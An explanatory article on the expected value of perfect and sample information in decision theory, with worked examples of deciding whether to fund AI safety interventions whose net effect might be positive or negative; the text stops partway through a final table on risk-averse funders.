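# Why information is worth most when an AI safety intervention might help or harm

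## What information is worth to someone who has to choose

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the consequences are uncertain, the value of information is how much better someone facing a choice can expect to do by learning something first. An oil company can use it to decide whether to survey a site before drilling, and a health service can use it to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders and researchers in the field often have to decide on an intervention (a grant, a research programme, a course for students, an essay) without knowing whether it would make things better or worse.

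### Net benefit and its sign

An intervention's net benefit, X, is the good it does minus the harm, compared with not doing it. The sign of X is negative if the intervention does more harm than good.

Nobody knows X exactly in advance, so a chooser has to work with a range of possible values and a probability for each. The mean is the expected value of X on present beliefs, found by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results. The spread is the standard deviation of X around that mean, which is roughly how far from the mean the truth is likely to lie. An intervention with a mean of zero and almost no spread would have little effect, but one with the same mean and a large spread might do a great deal of good or a great deal of damage, and the chooser cannot tell which.

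Many charitable projects risk little worse than wasted money, but there are reasons to take seriously the possibility that AI safety work does harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Research on it might make models better behaved, but it might also make them better products and so speed up the building of more powerful ones. Field-building, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety, might produce safety researchers, but some of them might go on to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or more useful whatever its effect on safety.

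For a company, X is measured in money, but AI safety has no agreed unit, so the grants in the examples below have payoffs in arbitrary units of good. All the numbers in these examples are assumptions for illustration.

### Information that cannot change the choice

Information has value for a decision only if it could change the choice. If a funder will make a grant whatever a study finds, the study is worth nothing for that decision, however careful or interesting it is.

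In the lecture slides *Value of Perfect Information*, Koller states the principle as a theorem. The value of observing something before acting is never negative, and it is zero if and only if the decision rule that was best without the observation is still best with it. The value can't be negative because the chooser can always ignore what they learn. The theorem leaves out the price of the observation and any effect it has other than through this choice. If a study delays a good project by a year, or its publication helps a careless developer, the chooser has to subtract that harm separately.

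Decision value is the worth that information has through its effect on a choice. A study can also satisfy curiosity, bring publicity to a cause or earn researchers scientific credit. Any of these may be reason enough to carry it out, but they don't help a funder judge whether to wait for the study before deciding. Decision value also depends on the particular decision, so results that arrive too late for one grant decision may still settle the next one.

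Decision value also differs from the amount of information in Claude Shannon's sense. Shannon's information theory measures how improbable a message is, regardless of its consequences. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, illustrated the difference in a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard concluded that a theory must include consequences as well as probabilities to describe how much uncertainty matters to someone with a decision to make.

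### Choosing now and choosing after learning

A chooser's prior beliefs are the probabilities they assign before seeing evidence, and their posterior beliefs are the probabilities they assign afterwards. A funder might at first think a project equally likely to help or to harm, then read the results of a pilot and conclude that it is four times as likely to help as to harm. The even odds are the prior, and the four-to-one odds are the posterior.

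Once the evidence is in, the rest is easy in principle: work out the expected payoff of each option on the posterior beliefs and take the option with the highest. It is harder to say what a study is worth before anyone has run it, since the results could turn out in many ways. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, give the procedure, which they call preposterior analysis:

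1. List the results that the study might produce.
2. For each result, work out which option the chooser would then take, and what payoff they would then expect from it.
3. Average those payoffs, weighting each by how probable the result is on the prior beliefs.

The average is what the chooser can expect if they wait for the study. The value of the study is that average minus what they can expect if they decide today.

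The simplest version of this calculation imagines a study with no error at all. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better the chooser expects to do if someone tells them the true X before they choose. In one line, it is:

*expected payoff of choosing after learning, minus expected payoff of choosing now.*

Suppose a funder can either make a grant that is equally likely to yield +100 or −100, or do nothing, which yields 0. Without more information, both options have an expected value of 0. If the funder can learn the grant's true outcome before choosing, half the time they will learn that it is +100 and make the grant, and half the time they will learn that it is −100 and do nothing. They then get 50 on average, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 50 − 0 = 50.

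Now suppose the outcomes are +100 or +20, again with equal chances. The funder is still uncertain, and the two outcomes still differ greatly, but the grant beats doing nothing in both cases, so the funder makes it with or without the information. Choosing now and choosing after learning the outcome are both worth 60, so the EVPI is 0. The table adds a case between these two, in which the possible harm is much smaller than the possible good.

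| Outcomes, with equal chances | Choosing now | Choosing after learning | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 or −100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| +100 or −20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| +100 or +20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the first two rows the funder has the same even chance of being wrong about the sign, but the information is worth five times as much in the first row because a mistake there would lose five times as much. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, define EVPI in this way for health services choosing between treatments. It is the loss the chooser should expect because even the best choice on present evidence may turn out to be wrong. In the middle row the funder makes the grant and half the time suffers an avoidable loss of 20, which averages to 10.

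The last row shows that the most uncertain questions are not always the ones most worth studying, though people often assume they are. If the +100 in that row were +1,000, the spread would be more than ten times as large, but the EVPI would still be zero. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites Gould's general result from 1974 that greater uncertainty in the prior does not necessarily make information more valuable.

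*Expected value of information* (Tomasik, 2007) values a finding by comparing, on the same updated beliefs, the option that now looks best with the option the chooser would have taken without the finding. It would be a mistake to measure the value by how much the finding raises the chooser's expectations, because bad news would then have negative value. Suppose the funder in the first row was about to make the grant when they learned that the outcome would be −100. Their opinion of the grant drops by 100, but they now do nothing and get 0 instead of −100, so the bad news was worth 100 to them. Good news would have been worth nothing, because they were going to make the grant anyway. The average of 100 and 0 is the EVPI of 50.

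### Whose probabilities

All of these values depend on the prior, which can differ from person to person. Suppose a second funder considers the first grant in the table but gives +100 a probability of 90 per cent. This funder would make the grant now and expect 80, or expect 90 if they could first learn which outcome the grant would have. Their EVPI is therefore 10, compared with 50 for the funder with even odds. The two could agree on everything about a research proposal's methods and still disagree sharply over what it is worth, without either making an arithmetic error.

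Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that a calculation that starts from personal probabilities is better than a guess. They argued that a responsible manager's judgements usually rest on a good deal of objective evidence, and that putting numbers on those judgements helps the manager stay consistent with that evidence. This defence is weaker in AI safety, where a funder may have little evidence of any kind behind a prior. Even then, the calculation shows which beliefs would make a study worth paying for, and so what two people who disagree about the study would have to argue about. Raiffa and Schlaifer expected the chooser to pick the serious options by intuition first, and to calculate only where it seemed likely to be worthwhile.

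### A ceiling on the value of any study

Real studies have errors, so they give only a noisy signal of the true X. The value of such a study is still the expected payoff of choosing after seeing it minus the expected payoff of choosing now. This is called the expected value of sample information. It depends on how noisy the signal is, but it can never exceed the EVPI, because someone who knows the true X can expect to do at least as well as someone who has only a noisy signal of it.

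This makes EVPI useful even though nobody can buy perfect information. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked what a company should pay for the service. The answer is an upper limit on what the company should pay for any real research into that quantity. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that no real engine can outperform and that engineers use as a benchmark. In the first grant above, a funder can reject any study that costs more than 50 without working out how accurate it would be. If a study costs less than 50, the funder needs to know how accurate it would be to decide whether it is worth buying.

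Howard's example shows that the value of information can be far out of proportion to the width of the uncertainty it removes. A company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. It knows only that its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is about 0.28. Learning the cost from the clairvoyant would raise the expected profit by about 0.01, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it to about 0.56.

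Knowing the rival's bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide. This is because the company can do more with the rival's bid. It can bid just below it and take the contract, or stay out if the price is too low. If it knew only the cost, it would adjust its bid somewhat, to between 1 and 1.5, and still not know whether it would win. Both facts together are worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows both can never lose money. Someone who values research questions one at a time may therefore undervalue a programme that answers several of them.

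### Where the concept comes from

The method was developed in business schools and engineering departments. *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (Schlaifer, 1959) set out the general approach for managers, and Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the mathematics at Harvard two years later. The statistician Leonard Savage had already worked out much of the philosophical basis for this use of probability. In a later preface to his own book, *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that Schlaifer's book had greatly influenced practical statistics and management, and that Schlaifer had reached his ideas wholly independently. Howard's 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", introduced the clairvoyant.

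It is less clear who came up with each piece first. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that any given formula in their book had more likely than not already been published, and they left it to historians to assign credit.

Bickel traces to Schlaifer and Raiffa the close study of an especially simple choice between two options, such as launching a product or not, where the payoff of one option is uncertain. Deciding whether to go ahead with an AI safety intervention is a choice of this form. The problem is simple enough to have exact answers, which more general problems lack. One of these answers is that information is worth most when the chooser has no preference between the two options.

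## Why the value is highest when the estimate is zero

Suppose a funder can make a grant or do nothing, and thinks the grant's net benefit X is equally likely to be +120, +40, −20 or −60. These numbers, like those for the other grants below, are invented. The mean is +20, so a funder who has to choose now makes the grant and expects 20. A funder who can learn X first makes the grant if X is +120 or +40, and does nothing if it is −20 or −60. They expect (120 + 40 + 0 + 0)/4 = 40, so the EVPI is 40 − 20 = 20.

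In symbols, the same calculation is:

*EVPI = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])*

E[ ] is the expected value of whatever is in the brackets, and max(0, X) is the larger of 0 and X. A chooser who knows X gets X when it is positive and 0 when it isn't, so they expect E[max(0, X)]. A chooser who knows only the mean, E[X], makes the grant only if the mean is positive, so they expect max(0, E[X]).

### The smaller of expected help and expected harm

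This formula has a simpler form that uses the grant's expected help and expected harm. Expected help is the average help over all four outcomes, counting harmful outcomes as 0, so it is (120 + 40 + 0 + 0)/4 = 40. Expected harm is the average harm over the same four outcomes, counting helpful outcomes as 0, so it is (0 + 0 + 20 + 60)/4 = 20. Averaging only over the outcomes where the grant helps would give 80, which is the wrong number to use here.

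The simpler form takes four steps:

1. The mean is expected help minus expected harm. For this grant, 40 − 20 = 20.
2. A chooser who knows X gets all of the help and avoids all of the harm, so their expected payoff is the expected help, 40.
3. If the mean is positive, a chooser without the information makes the grant and expects help minus harm. They fall short of the informed chooser by exactly the expected harm, so the EVPI equals the expected harm.
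4. If the mean is negative, a chooser without the information does nothing and gets 0. They fall short by exactly the expected help, so the EVPI equals the expected help.

A positive mean is one where expected help exceeds expected harm, and a negative mean is the reverse. So in every case:

*EVPI = expected help or expected harm, whichever is smaller*

This matches how a funder would think. A funder inclined to make the grant wants to know about the harm it might cause, while one inclined to turn it down wants to know about the good it might do.

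There is a third way to write the EVPI. Expected help plus expected harm is E|X|, the average size of the grant's effect regardless of its sign, and the difference between them is the mean. The smaller of two numbers is half of what remains when their difference is taken from their sum, so:

*EVPI = ½ (E|X| − |E[X]|)*

For the grant, this is (60 − 20)/2 = 20. The vertical bars mean dropping any minus sign. Information is therefore worth a lot when the effect is likely to be large in either direction (a high E|X|) and the chooser's present beliefs barely favor one direction over the other (a mean close to zero).

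X is a net figure, so a project that is certain to do 500 units of good and 500 units of damage has an X of 0, with no uncertainty. Expected help and expected harm are therefore both zero, and so is the EVPI, even though people might still argue fiercely about the project.

### Sliding the estimate up and down

Now suppose the funder becomes more or less optimistic about the grant but stays equally uncertain. The distribution of possible outcomes shifts up or down without changing shape.

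| Mean | Four equally likely outcomes | Expected help | Expected harm | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | +40, −40, −100, −140 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| −20 | +80, 0, −60, −100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 | +100, +20, −40, −80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| +20 | +120, +40, −20, −60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| +40 | +140, +60, 0, −40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| +80 | +180, +100, +40, 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The EVPI rises until the mean reaches zero and then falls. To see why, suppose every outcome improves by 1. Each outcome that already helps now helps by 1 more, so expected help goes up by the probability that the grant helps. Each outcome that does harm now does 1 less, so expected harm goes down by the probability that the grant harms. (For a discrete list of outcomes like this one, the probabilities change whenever an outcome crosses zero.)

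When the mean is negative, the EVPI equals the expected help, so as the mean increases, the EVPI rises at a rate of P(help), the probability that X is positive. When the mean is positive, the EVPI equals the expected harm, so it falls at a rate of P(harm), the probability that X is negative. In the table, two of the four outcomes do harm as the mean goes from 0 to +20, and the EVPI falls by 10, half the increase in the mean. Only one does harm as the mean goes from +40 to +80, and the EVPI again falls by 10, which is a quarter of the increase.

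The value of information peaks at a mean of zero whatever the shape of the distribution, even if it is lopsided, has two humps, or consists of a few separate outcomes. The shape affects only how high the peak is and how steeply the value drops on each side. For instance, if a grant with a mean of zero has a 90 per cent chance of helping, the value drops much faster when the funder becomes more pessimistic than when they become more optimistic.

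On a graph with the mean along the horizontal axis, the expected payoff of choosing now is a bent line, flat at zero while the mean is negative and then rising one for one with the mean. The expected payoff of choosing after learning X rises more gradually and never goes below the bent line. The EVPI is the vertical gap between them, which is widest at the bend, where the mean is zero.

### How the spread limits the value

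A mean of zero makes information valuable only if the spread of possible effects is also large. A grant for a pamphlet that almost nobody will read might well have a mean of zero, but its expected help and expected harm are both tiny, so information about it is worth little.

The spread also gives an upper limit that holds for every distribution. For any given shape, the EVPI is highest when the mean is zero, and it is then half of E|X|. With a mean of zero, E|X| is the average distance between X and its mean. That average distance can never be more than the standard deviation, because the standard deviation squares the distances before averaging them and so gives extra weight to the large ones. It follows that:

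*EVPI ≤ ½ × standard deviation*

If a funder's standard deviation for a grant is 100, they can reject any study of it that costs more than 50, without knowing the mean or the shape of the distribution. A grant's EVPI reaches this limit of half the standard deviation only when the grant has two equally likely outcomes, the same distance above and below zero. The grant with even odds of +100 and −100, which had an EVPI of 50, is an example. The four-outcome grant has a standard deviation of about 68, so its limit is about 34. Its EVPI is 30 when its mean is zero and 20 when its mean is +20.

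### The formula for a normal distribution

If beliefs about X follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the mean and the spread determine the EVPI exactly. Schlaifer derived the formula in 1959, and Bickel gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

*EVPI = σ [φ(c) − |c| Φ(−|c|)], where c = mean/σ*

Each symbol has a plain meaning:

- σ is the standard deviation of X.
- c is the mean measured in standard deviations, so it is a measure of how far the chooser is from having no preference.
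- φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve (the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) at the point c. It equals e^(−c²/2)/√(2π), which is about 0.399 at c = 0 and gets smaller in both directions.
- Φ(−|c|) is the area under the same curve to the left of −|c|. It is also the probability that the option the chooser now prefers is the wrong one.

The derivation is short enough to be a problem on a university exercise sheet, *Value of information calculations for a Gaussian example*. X equals the mean plus σz, where z is a standard normal variable, so X is positive when z is greater than −c. Expected help is the integral of (mean + σz)φ(z) over those values of z. The mean term integrates to mean × Φ(c), because Φ(c) is the probability that z is greater than −c. The σ term integrates to σφ(c), because the integral of zφ(z) from a to b is φ(a) − φ(b). Expected help is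 therefore mean × Φ(c) + σφ(c). If the mean is positive, the payoff of choosing now is the mean, and subtracting it gives the formula. If the mean is negative, the payoff of choosing now is 0, so the expression already equals the formula.

With σ fixed at 100, the results are:

| Mean | c | Chance that the preferred option is wrong | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 39.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 31% | 19.8 |
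| 100 | 1 | 16% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.85 |

Negative means give the same figures, because the normal curve is symmetrical. The value drops quickly as the mean rises because the funder is less likely to be wrong about making the grant, and loses less on average if they are wrong. At a mean of 0, they have a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, with an average loss of about 80 if they are. At a mean of 200, the chance is 2.3 per cent and the average loss is about 37.

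In the formula, how close the mean is to zero depends on its distance in standard deviations. If the mean is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, the EVPI is still 88 per cent of its peak. At half a standard deviation it is about 50 per cent, and at two standard deviations it is about 2 per cent. A mean of +50 is therefore close to zero for a grant with a standard deviation of 500, but far from zero for one with a standard deviation of 20.

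Bickel gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so c is 0.5 and there is a 31 per cent chance that the well will lose money. The formula gives an EVPI of $3.96 million. If the company instead expected the well to break even, with the same standard deviation, the EVPI would be about $8 million. Perfect information would be worth about twice as much, even though the well would be a worse prospect.

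For a normal distribution with a mean other than zero, the EVPI grows proportionally faster than the spread. With a mean of +50, the EVPI is 0.2 when the spread is 25, 4.2 when it is 50, 19.8 when it is 100, and 57 when it is 200. Once the spread is much larger than the mean, the mean hardly matters, and the EVPI is close to 0.4 times the spread.

A change in beliefs will often move the mean and the spread together. For example, a funder who hears about a new way a project could succeed might become both more optimistic and less certain. *Comparative static analysis of information value in a canonical decision problem*, a technical note on the normal case, derives conditions under which the EVPI rises when both change. In the formula, each extra unit of spread adds φ(c) to the EVPI, and each unit by which the mean moves away from zero subtracts Φ(−|c|). At c = 1 these are 0.24 and 0.16, so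 if the mean and the spread both rise by one unit, the information becomes slightly more valuable. If a funder doubles a grant and this doubles every possible outcome, c stays the same and the EVPI doubles.

The normal formula is least reliable when the mean is far from zero, because the EVPI then depends on the tail of the distribution, where there is usually the least evidence. For example, a grant with a 94.7 per cent chance of +224 and a 5.3 per cent chance of −224 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, like the bottom row of the table, but its EVPI is 11.8 instead of 0.85. This is the highest EVPI possible for that mean and standard deviation, and the general limit is ½[√(mean² + σ²) − |mean|]. Someone who is fairly confident that a project does good should therefore consider how bad the unlikely outcomes could be before using a bell curve to dismiss a study.

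### A mean of zero is different from even odds of harm

If the distribution of a project's effects is normal, or symmetrical in some other way, a mean of zero implies a 50 per cent chance of doing harm. The chance can be different when the possible harm and the possible help differ in size. For example, a project that would probably be mildly useful but might cause a serious accident could have a mean of zero even though its chance of doing harm is below 50 per cent.

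Suppose a grant will yield either +10 or −90. The table shows how the EVPI depends on the chance that it helps.

| Chance of help | Expected help | Expected harm | Mean | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 | −40 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 18 | −10 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | +5 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.9 | +9 | 0.9 |

The information is worth most to a funder who is 90 per cent sure that the grant would help. At even odds, the sign of X is as uncertain as it can be, but the EVPI is only 5. The possible harm is nine times as large as the possible help, so a funder at even odds can easily decide to turn the grant down. The information helps them only if they learn from it that they are missing a gain of 10. The standard deviation is also larger at even odds (50, compared with 30 at a 90 per cent chance of help), so we can't find the case where information is worth most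 by looking for the most uncertain sign or the largest spread.

The two outcomes in these rows stay fixed and only their probabilities change, so the rows don't come from shifting a single distribution. The value of information still peaks at a mean of zero. As the chance of help rises, expected help rises and expected harm falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. This happens when the chance of help equals the size of the possible harm divided by the sum of the two sizes, here 90/(90 + 10), or 90 per cent. If the outcomes were +90 and −10, the peak would be at a 10 per cent chance of help.

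From its peak, the value also drops much faster if the funder becomes more confident that the grant helps than if they become less confident. Going from 90 to 95 per cent confidence halves the EVPI, while going from 90 to 80 per cent reduces it by only a ninth. When the possible harm is much larger than the possible help, people who disagree slightly about how unlikely the harm is can disagree widely about what a study is worth.

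Someone who says they have no idea whether an intervention would help or harm has described the odds but not the mean effect. The value of a study to them also depends on how good the good outcomes would be and how bad the bad ones would be.

### The theorems and their conditions

Several researchers have proved versions of the result under progressively less restrictive conditions. Bickel reports that Mehrez and Stulman proved in 1982 that the EVPI is highest when the expected value of accepting a project equals the value of rejecting it. Their theorem assumes that the chooser is risk-neutral, caring only about the expected payoff, and that the distribution shifts without changing shape.

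Because of the condition about shape, the theorem applies only to a single grant at different means. A funder choosing among several grants, with money to study only one, has to look at both the mean and the spread, since the grant with the mean closest to zero isn't necessarily the most worth studying. For example, if beliefs are normally distributed, a grant with a mean of +50 and a spread of 200 has an EVPI of 57, while one with a mean of 0 and a spread of 100 has an EVPI of 40.

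Fatti, Mehrez and Pachter (1987), in *Bounds and properties of the expected value of sample information*, extended the theorem to imperfect studies. For a decision to accept or reject an investment project, they showed that moving the prior mean away from zero in either direction lowers the value of a study. The reason is much the same as for perfect information. A noisy study changes the chooser's estimate of X without revealing X itself. Before the study, that future estimate is uncertain and its average is the present mean, so the argument about expected help and expected harm applies to it in place of X.

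*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* (Delquié, 2008) contains the most general statement about how preference affects the value of information. Earlier researchers had looked for simple rules connecting this value to features of the decision, mostly without success. Delquié argued that it depends mainly on how strongly the chooser prefers one option to the others before learning anything. The value is highest when they have no preference, and it falls as their preference gets stronger. This explains why simple rules were hard to find. Making a project steadily more attractive first brings a reluctant chooser to indifference and then past it, so the value of information rises and then falls.

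Delquié's theorem holds for any attitude to risk, provided the value of information is measured in units of utility, a scale of how much the chooser cares about each outcome. The most that a chooser would pay for the information follows the same pattern if utility is linear (each extra unit of payoff counts as much as the last) and, under a further condition, if utility is exponential. For other kinds of utility, the pattern may hold only approximately. A similar problem arises when someone has several different decisions to make and wants to know which most needs research. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the gain in utility and the buying price are guaranteed to rank the information in the same order only if utility is linear. The calculations for the invented grants assume linear utility, so the two measures agree.

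De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, consider decisions with any number of options, not just yes-or-no choices. Information still has value only if it could change the choice. In one of their examples, a safe option pays 2 in either of two states of the world. A second option pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and a third pays nothing in the first state and 2.5 in the second. The safe option is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If someone starts at 1/2, a study that is certain to leave them within that range has no value to them. If they start at exactly 4/5, they are indifferent between the safe option and the third one, so any evidence that moves their belief at all has some value.

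The value of a small amount of information depends on how close the choice is. Suppose a grant will have an outcome of either +100 or −100, and some evidence is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of +100 by five percentage points. For a funder who starts at 50 per cent, the evidence is worth 5. If it moved the probability by ten points, it would be worth 10, so for this funder the value is proportional to the size of the shift. A funder who starts at 70 per cent would make the grant whatever the evidence showed, so it is worth nothing to them in either case.

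The relationship is different again if the funder is deciding how much to spend and a slight change in belief would slightly change the amount. De Lara and Gossner show that the value of information then grows roughly with the square of how far beliefs move. Weak evidence is worth something in that case, but not much, because spending slightly too much or too little is only a small mistake. A choice between two options doesn't allow such small adjustments, which is why weak evidence can be worth having when the options are evenly matched.

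### When more uncertainty makes information less valuable

Gould (1974) showed with a counterexample that greater uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. In *The Determinants of Information Value*, Hilton (1981) concluded that some features of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and the person making it do not.

Plummer (1985) gives a numerical counterexample in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information*. A firm has to decide how much of an input to buy, but the input's productivity depends on a condition the firm doesn't know. Productivity is 1 when the condition is medium and 0.19 when it is low or high. If the probabilities of low, medium and high are 40, 20 and 40 per cent, knowing the condition in advance is worth $11.51. Plummer then moves probability from the middle to the two ends, making them 45, 10 and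 45 per cent. This makes the condition more uncertain, but the value of knowing it drops to $6.98.

This is because the low and high conditions are equally bad for the firm. The chance that productivity is 0.19 has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, so the firm is more uncertain about the condition but less uncertain about productivity, which is what it needs to know.

In a choice between making a grant and doing nothing, more uncertainty raises the value of information if the uncertainty is about the net benefit itself. Plummer reports that Gould proved this for payoffs that are linear in the unknown quantity, meaning that each extra unit of the unknown changes the payoff by the same amount. If the unknown net benefit is X, the payoff is X for making the grant and always 0 for doing nothing, so both are linear in X.

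"More uncertainty" here means a mean-preserving spread, a change that moves probability outwards from the centre of a distribution without changing the mean. In the four-outcome grant, suppose the +40 outcome splits into two equally likely ones, +100 and −20. The mean is still +20, so choosing now is worth as much as before. But a funder who knows X can take the +100 and avoid the −20, so expected help rises from 40 to 42.5, and the EVPI rises from 20 to 22.5. If the +120 outcome splits into +180 and +60 instead, the EVPI stays at 20, because the funder would make the grant in both cases. A mean-preserving spread never lowers the EVPI, and raises it if the funder has more to gain by switching.

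A larger standard deviation doesn't by itself guarantee a higher EVPI. Compare two grants that both have a mean of zero. One has even odds of +50 and −50, which gives a standard deviation of 50 and an EVPI of 25. The other has a 99 per cent chance of +10 and a 1 per cent chance of −990. Its standard deviation is about twice as large, at about 100, but its EVPI is only 9.9. The second grant is not a mean-preserving spread of the first, because its bad outcome is further from zero but its good outcome is closer. A funder who learns the truth about the second grant will almost always learn that it would do a small amount of good, and can then fund it. Very occasionally they will avoid a disaster, but the disaster is so unlikely that avoiding it adds just 9.9 to the expected value.

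## How other options and imperfect studies change the result

The results so far assume that the money would achieve nothing if the funder turned the grant down, that the funder can respond to a harmful project only by refusing to fund it, that the funder cares only about the expected payoff, and that a study reveals X exactly. Few real decisions meet all four assumptions. The examples below drop one at a time, using an invented grant whose net benefit has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Under all four assumptions, the grant's EVPI is 39.9 when the mean is 0 and 8.3 when the mean is 100 or −100.

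### When the money has another use

A funder who turns down a grant can usually spend the money on something else. The funding bar, b, is the value that the same money would produce in its next best use. The funder now has to compare X with b instead of with zero, so the EVPI becomes:

*EVPI = E[max(b, X)] − max(b, E[X])*

Bickel sets up the problem this way from the start, with one option that has a sure payoff b of any size. Subtracting b from both options doesn't change the difference between them, so every earlier result still holds with X − b in place of X. In the normal formula, c becomes (mean − b)/σ, and the peak moves from a mean of zero to a mean of b.

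| Mean | Chance that the grant does harm | EVPI with no other use for the money | EVPI with a bar of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 84% | 8.3 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 50% | 39.9 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 31% | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 16% | 8.3 | 39.9 |
| 200 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 8.3 |

If a grant has a mean value of 100 and only a 16 per cent chance of doing harm, a funder with no other use for the money has little reason to study it. If the best alternative use of the money is also worth 100, the funder has no preference between the two, and perfect information is worth 39.9. Half the time, that information would lead them to spend the money elsewhere. In about two thirds of those cases, the grant would have done some good, but less than 100.

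When the mean is zero, the sign of X is as uncertain as it can be, yet with a bar of 100 the EVPI is only 8.3. Suppose a study could reveal the sign of X with no error, but nothing about its size. If the funder learns that the grant would do harm, they spend the money elsewhere, as they already planned to. If they learn that it would help, their estimate of X rises from 0 to about 80, which is below the bar, so they still spend the money elsewhere. Neither result changes their decision, so the study is worth nothing to them. The whole 8.3 comes from the one-in-six chance that X is above 100, which the funder can discover only by learning how large X is.

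The bar is often uncertain as well. If a study is only about the grant, the funder can use the expected value of the bar in the formula, provided the two uncertainties are independent. Studying the alternative may also be worthwhile. Suppose the grant and the bar both have a mean of 100, and the bar has a standard deviation of 50. Learning the value of the grant is worth 39.9, learning the value of the bar is worth 19.9, and learning both is worth 44.6. Learning both is worth less than the sum of the separate values because either fact alone would often settle the choice. Howard found the opposite for the company bidding for a contract.

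### When the funder can also oppose the project

Some decision-makers can do more than refuse to support a project. A foundation that learns that a type of project does harm might fund criticism of it or persuade other funders to stop supporting it. Suppose opposing the project yields −kX, where k measures how effective opposition is compared with support. If k is 0.5, opposing the project yields +50 when X is −100, and −50 when X is +100.

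A funder who knows X supports the project if it helps and opposes it if it harms, so their expected payoff is the expected help plus k times the expected harm. If the mean is positive, a funder who doesn't know X supports the project and gets the expected help minus the expected harm. This is lower than the informed funder's payoff by (1 + k) times the expected harm. If the mean is negative, the uninformed funder opposes the project and gets k times the amount by which expected harm exceeds expected help, which is lower by (1 + k) times the expected help. The EVPI is therefore 1 + k times as large as before at every mean, and it still peaks at a mean of zero. With k at 0.5, the EVPI for the invented grant rises from 39.9 to 59.8 at a mean of 0, and from 8.3 to 12.5 at a mean of 100.

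In practice, opposition would probably have downsides, such as using staff time or losing goodwill. Suppose k is 1 and these downsides subtract 100 from the value of opposition whatever happens. Opposition is then better than doing nothing only if the funder's estimate of X is below −100. The funder now has no preference between their two best options at two means, 0 and −100, and the EVPI peaks at 48.2 at each. It drops to 39.6 halfway between them, at −50, because doing nothing is clearly the best choice there on present beliefs.

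The bar and the option to oppose each give the funder another choice, but only the option to oppose raises the value of information everywhere. Hilton proved in 1981 that adding options has no consistent effect on this value. For example, if a funder gains an alternative that beats the grant whatever X is, learning about X has no value.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, identifies which new options raise the value of all information, whatever the chooser believes at the start. A new option does so if it becomes the best choice for some beliefs and replaces only one existing option there. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor is treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place, and can only put it in a cast or do nothing. If surgery becomes available, it replaces just one of these options as the best choice for some beliefs, so all information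 becomes at least as valuable as before. If the new treatment is instead a course of gentle exercises, it replaces both options when the doctor is unsure which is better. Even a slight clue could have helped that doctor choose between a cast and nothing, but the doctor will now prescribe the exercises with or without it.

By this test, the option to oppose always makes information more valuable, because opposing replaces only doing nothing. A funding bar fails the test because it also replaces making the grant whenever the grant's mean is positive but below the bar.

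If a funder's current beliefs are held fixed, adding an option they would not choose today can raise the value of information but can't lower it, because their expected payoff from choosing now stays the same and their expected payoff from choosing after learning can't fall. In the table, a funder whose mean is 200 would make the grant with or without the bar of 100, and the bar raises the EVPI from 0.85 to 8.3. A funder whose mean is 0 would switch to the alternative immediately, and their EVPI falls.

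### When the funder is averse to risk

Suppose a funder counts each unit of harm as twice as bad as a unit of help is good. In this funder's weighted units, the value of perfect information is the smaller of the expected help and twice the expected harm. The value peaks at a mean of about 28, where the two are equal. At a mean of zero, the funder is no longer undecided and turns the grant down, because they count the expected harm as 79.8 against expected help of 39.9.

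Decision analysts more often represent risk aversion with exponential utility, which needs only one number, the chooser's risk tolerance, R. Someone with a risk tolerance of 100 would be close to indifferent about a bet with even odds of winning 100 or losing 50. If beliefs about X are normal, the grant is worth as much to such a chooser as a sure payoff of:

*mean − σ²/(2R)*

With σ and R both at 100, the deduction for risk is 50. The funder is therefore indifferent between making the grant and doing nothing when the mean is 50, even though the grant then has a 69 per cent chance of helping. Bickel derives the most that such a funder would pay for information. At the point of indifference, perfect information is worth −R ln[2Φ(−c)], or 48.3 for this grant. The table gives the values at other means, calculated with the full formula.

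| Mean | Value of perfect information, risk-neutral funder | Value with a risk tolerance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
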